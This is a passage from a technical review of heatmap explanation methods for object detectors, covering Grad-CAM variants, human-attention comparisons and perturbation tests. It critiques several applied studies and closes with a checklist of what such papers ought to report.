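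They compared these maps with heatmaps for YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, which they had trained on 69,400 other photographs from the same driving dataset. In a parallel experiment, they used two classifiers, 144 ImageNet pictures, and eye movements from people who either named the object or explained its label.

Grad-CAM's maps for the detectors marked many areas unrelated to the detected vehicles. Liu and colleagues therefore also built FullGrad-CAM, which does not average the gradients:

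H(p) = Σₘ scale( max(0, Σₖ gₖᵐ(p) · Aₖ(p)) )

Here m indexes the detections in the photograph, gₖᵐ is the gradient of detection m's class score, and "scale" rescales each detection's map to run from 0 to 1. The expression inside "scale" is HiResCAM's formula. Summing over m produces one map for all the detections, which matches the volunteers' task of finding every vehicle. A second version, FullGrad-CAM++, sets negative gradients to zero first, as LayerCAM does.

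Liu and colleagues scored plausibility and faithfulness separately. They measured plausibility as the similarity between a heatmap and the human attention map, mainly their correlation. For faithfulness, they removed or restored the hottest pixels in small steps and recorded the change in the model's confidence. They scored deletion by the fall in confidence, so a higher score is better, which reverses the usual convention. Both the deletion and restoration tests need only a ranking of the pixels, so they work equally well on a human attention map.

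The human maps were less faithful than the Grad-CAM maps for the classifiers, but for the detectors they scored better than the computed heatmaps on insertion in most cases, and also on deletion for YOLOv5s. FullGrad-CAM seemed to score better than the human maps on deletion for Faster R-CNN, but Liu and colleagues discount this result because fragmented heatmaps can distort the deletion score.

The volunteers knew nothing about how the detectors worked. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors probably use similar features to find vehicles, and that current heatmap methods fail to capture those features.

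### Position as a simpler explanation

Human gaze and detector scores may instead both depend on where the vehicles are. People searching for cars look at cars, and hiding a whole car lowers its detection score no matter which parts the detector uses. A map can therefore score well just by covering the vehicles, even if people and detectors rely on different parts of them.

The scoring rule favours maps that cover whole objects. For the detectors only, Liu and colleagues stopped each test when the altered area equalled the total area of the detected boxes. If the vehicles fill 10% of a photograph, a test using a map that covers them completely will have removed them all by the end. FullGrad-CAM's map for YOLOv5s highlights only a small spot on each object, so the test soon runs out of useful pixels to remove. In a shorter conference paper on the same experiment, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable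 AI for Object Detection* (2023), FullGrad-CAM did better than the human maps when only a small area was deleted and fell behind later, which is consistent with this explanation.

A test on COCO supports the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues evaluated one randomly chosen object per image, plain Grad-CAM scored 0.647 on deletion and 0.129 on insertion, compared with 0.407 and 0.005 for FullGrad-CAM. Grad-CAM's maps are worse at separating objects but cover more of the image.

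Liu and colleagues then built HAG-XAI, a version of FullGrad-CAM with eight adjustable parameters, and tuned it so that its heatmaps resembled the human maps. The table shows the results for YOLOv5s on the driving photographs.

| Adjustable parts | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with human map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 0.010 | 0.36 |
| Blur only | 0.561 | 0.081 | 0.67 |
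| Blur, weights for positive and negative values, scaling by area | 0.566 | 0.084 | 0.69 |

The blur alone accounts for about 95% of the gain on both faithfulness scores. Because the blur has the same shape everywhere, the gaze data was mostly used to set how widely the heatmap spreads, and it added hardly any information about which parts of a car matter.

Across images, heatmaps that resembled human gaze more closely were only slightly more faithful on insertion, with a correlation of 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. On deletion, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. A stronger correlation would be expected if people and detectors relied on the same features as well as the same positions, but these results do not rule out shared features. A fair test would compare the human maps with equally soft spots at the centre of each detected box, a control that the experiment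 did not include.

In the journal version, *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models* (2024), Liu and colleagues also measured users' trust. For classifiers, HAG-XAI made the heatmaps more plausible but less faithful, and it raised users' trust.

### A heatmap as the reason for fewer missed trucks

Applied papers often use heatmaps to explain why a new detector performs better. In *FireRescue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 15,980 images of fire and rescue scenes, many from drones. They modified YOLOv12 to find fire trucks, firefighters, flames and smoke, adding an attention module that reweights the feature maps and a different method of enlarging them.

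On the test images, the smallest version of the new model found 65.7% of the annotated objects, compared with 62.6% for ordinary YOLOv12. The next size up found 67.8%, compared with 67.4%. The gain in precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, is unclear because Xu and colleagues give the smallest model's precision as 91.1% in one table and 81.1% in another. Ordinary YOLOv12 had a precision of 79.1%.

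Xu and colleagues then made Grad-CAM maps for three difficult scenes they had selected. In two of them, the new model's heat was on the fire trucks, while the original model's map was cool where that model had missed a truck. They write that the maps "clearly reveal the reason" for the misses and confirm that the attention module directs the model to important targets.

Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy figures but inferred this explanation from three pairs of pictures. They don't state the target or the layer. If the target included only predictions that already scored well, as in the widely copied YOLOv8 script, a missed truck would contribute little to it. The truck's region would then be cool whatever had caused the miss, so the heatmap couldn't explain it. The new model also differs from the original in two ways, so the maps can't isolate the effect of the attention module.

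In the third scene, the original model mistook ordinary vehicles for fire trucks. Xu and colleagues interpret the mix of red and green on these vehicles as a sign that channels for different classes were responding together. But a Grad-CAM map has only one value at each position, and in the usual colour scale green means a mid-range value.

Some of these ideas would be easy to test. For example, Xu and colleagues think the new model recognised half-hidden trucks by their folding arms. They could cover an arm in one copy of an image and an equally large part of the truck in another, then compare how far the score falls.

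### Heatmaps at odds with accuracy

*A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* shows a much clearer contradiction between heatmaps and accuracy for fish than for coral. The study trained each detector on different shares of the fish photographs and tested it on the same images each time. The table gives accuracy as average precision over a range of IoU thresholds. The overlap columns give a heatmap score called "average BBox IoU", which appears to measure how well the hot region matches the box.

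| Detector | Accuracy, 25% of data | Accuracy, all data | Overlap, 25% of data | Overlap, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 0.698 | 0.783 | 0.680 | 0.566 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.731 | 0.802 | 0.645 | 0.585 |
| YOLOv10 | 0.726 | 0.796 | 0.627 | 0.552 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.715 | 0.796 | 0.669 | 0.549 |

For all four detectors, more training data raised accuracy but lowered the heatmaps' overlap scores. Yet the paper describes the example heatmaps for fish as generally improving with more data, which does not match those scores.

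The paper infers that Grad-CAM is poorly suited to YOLO because Grad-CAM assumes a single class prediction for the whole image. Choosing one raw prediction as the target would partly solve this problem. The study also used a different layer for each YOLO version, so differences between versions may come from the choice of layer.

Falling overlap doesn't show that the heatmaps are wrong, either. A detector trained on more fish might need only a distinctive fin, or might have learned to use the surrounding water or reef. Covering the fish and the background separately would help distinguish these possibilities.

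### Two studies that altered the image

The seal study by Zhou and colleagues went further than these two papers by changing the photographs and rerunning the detector. It also reports the target used for its heatmaps (the class score of one prediction) and the layer (the last block of Faster R-CNN's backbone).

Zhou and colleagues divided each of 76 test photographs into small segments. They altered whichever segment lowered the detection's confidence most, then the next, until the confidence fell below 0.5 or they reached 80 steps. A detection counted as the same seal if its label matched and its IoU with the original box was above 0.2.

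| Change to the segments | Detections suppressed | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant background colour | 97% | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 80% | 0.87 |
| Blur | 21% | 0.27 |

Most detections remained after the blur, so the detector can often recognize a seal from its coarse shape. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that it relies on the animals' bodies rather than on shortcuts from the context. The test can't show that the detector doesn't use such shortcuts, because only segments that touched the box, or sometimes a thin ring around it, were eligible, and ice further away always stayed in the picture.

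Zhou and colleagues chose the segments without using the heatmaps. To compare the faithfulness of the LayerCAM and HiResCAM maps, they would have to remove segments in the order given by each heatmap. They acknowledge that altering the images may affect the detector in ways unrelated to the missing evidence.

They report a 100% success rate for black masks and call it better than the 97% for the background colour. But the 100% apparently covers only the 40 of 76 photographs in which black masking worked.

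Ben Hassine (2025) tested the role of context more directly in *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, a graduation project with the German Aerospace Center. Ben Hassine trained YOLOv11 to find vehicles in aerial photographs and explained its detections with several methods. The heatmaps mostly highlighted roofs, shadows and parts of the surroundings.

In one photograph, the detector missed a car near a building. The car's D-RISE map had its lowest values on the building, which suggested that the building was lowering the car's score. When Ben Hassine covered the building with black, the detector reported the car with a confidence of 0.51, above the threshold of 0.25. In another photograph, covering the rear of a long truck produced a smaller box with a higher confidence.

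These tests are valuable because the heatmap indicated beforehand which region to cover and whether the score would rise or fall. But they are single examples, and Ben Hassine did not cover other regions of the same size for comparison. The claim about shadows is weaker because it is based on the heatmaps, without a separate test that removed only a shadow.

Ben Hassine also developed a new version of HiResCAM. Ordinary HiResCAM gave only a small blob on each vehicle, because the score of a YOLO box comes from a single grid cell. The new version traces each active cell back to the pixels that influence it, blurs the result, and combines the maps of overlapping raw predictions. The table gives insertion minus deletion for what appear to be three photographs. For the second photograph, the differences were calculated from the published insertion and deletion scores, because the printed differences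 do not match those scores.

| Photograph | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | New version | D-RISE | D-CLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.16 | −0.17 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Second | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Third | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The new version does about as well as the two masking methods and much better than ordinary HiResCAM. But it also spreads a small blob over more of the vehicle, as the blur in HAG-XAI did. A blurred spot at the centre of the box might score just as well on such small objects. Three photographs are also too few to rank the methods.

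### What a paper has to report

A heatmap counts as evidence about a detector only if readers can tell what it explains and how it could have turned out differently. A paper should therefore report:

1. The target. Name the exact number, such as the class score of one raw prediction, and say so if it is a sum over many predictions.
2. The layer. Give its name and grid size, and keep the choice comparable when comparing detectors.
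3. The matching rule. Explain how the software traced the final box to a raw prediction, and which box counts as the same detection after the image changes.
4. The rescaling. State whether each map has its own colour scale, and whether the software erased heat outside the boxes.
5. The choice of images. Use a random sample or the whole test set, and count the failures. Hand-picked examples can illustrate a result but can't establish it.
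6. A control map. Score a soft spot at the centre of each box in the same way as the heatmap.
7. A perturbation test. Remove regions in the order given by the heatmap, and compare the effect with removing equally large regions elsewhere.

The table shows how the four applied studies measure up.

| Item | Fire rescue | Underwater | Seals | Aerial vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | not stated | a class score, box not stated | class score of one prediction | confidence of one raw prediction |
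| Layer | not stated | varies by version | last backbone block | depends on object size |
| Matching rule | not stated | not stated | same label, IoU above 0.2 | not stated for the deletion test |
| Rescaling | not stated | not stated | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Images | three selected scenes | number not stated | 76 test photographs | apparently three for the scores |
| Control map | none | none | none | none |
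| Perturbation test | none | none | yes, but not ordered by the heatmaps | yes |

Even a small applied project can include controls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* compared its Grad-CAM maps with a random removal order on 200 test images. It also scrambled the classifier's last layers, and the maps became almost uniform and no longer matched the hand.
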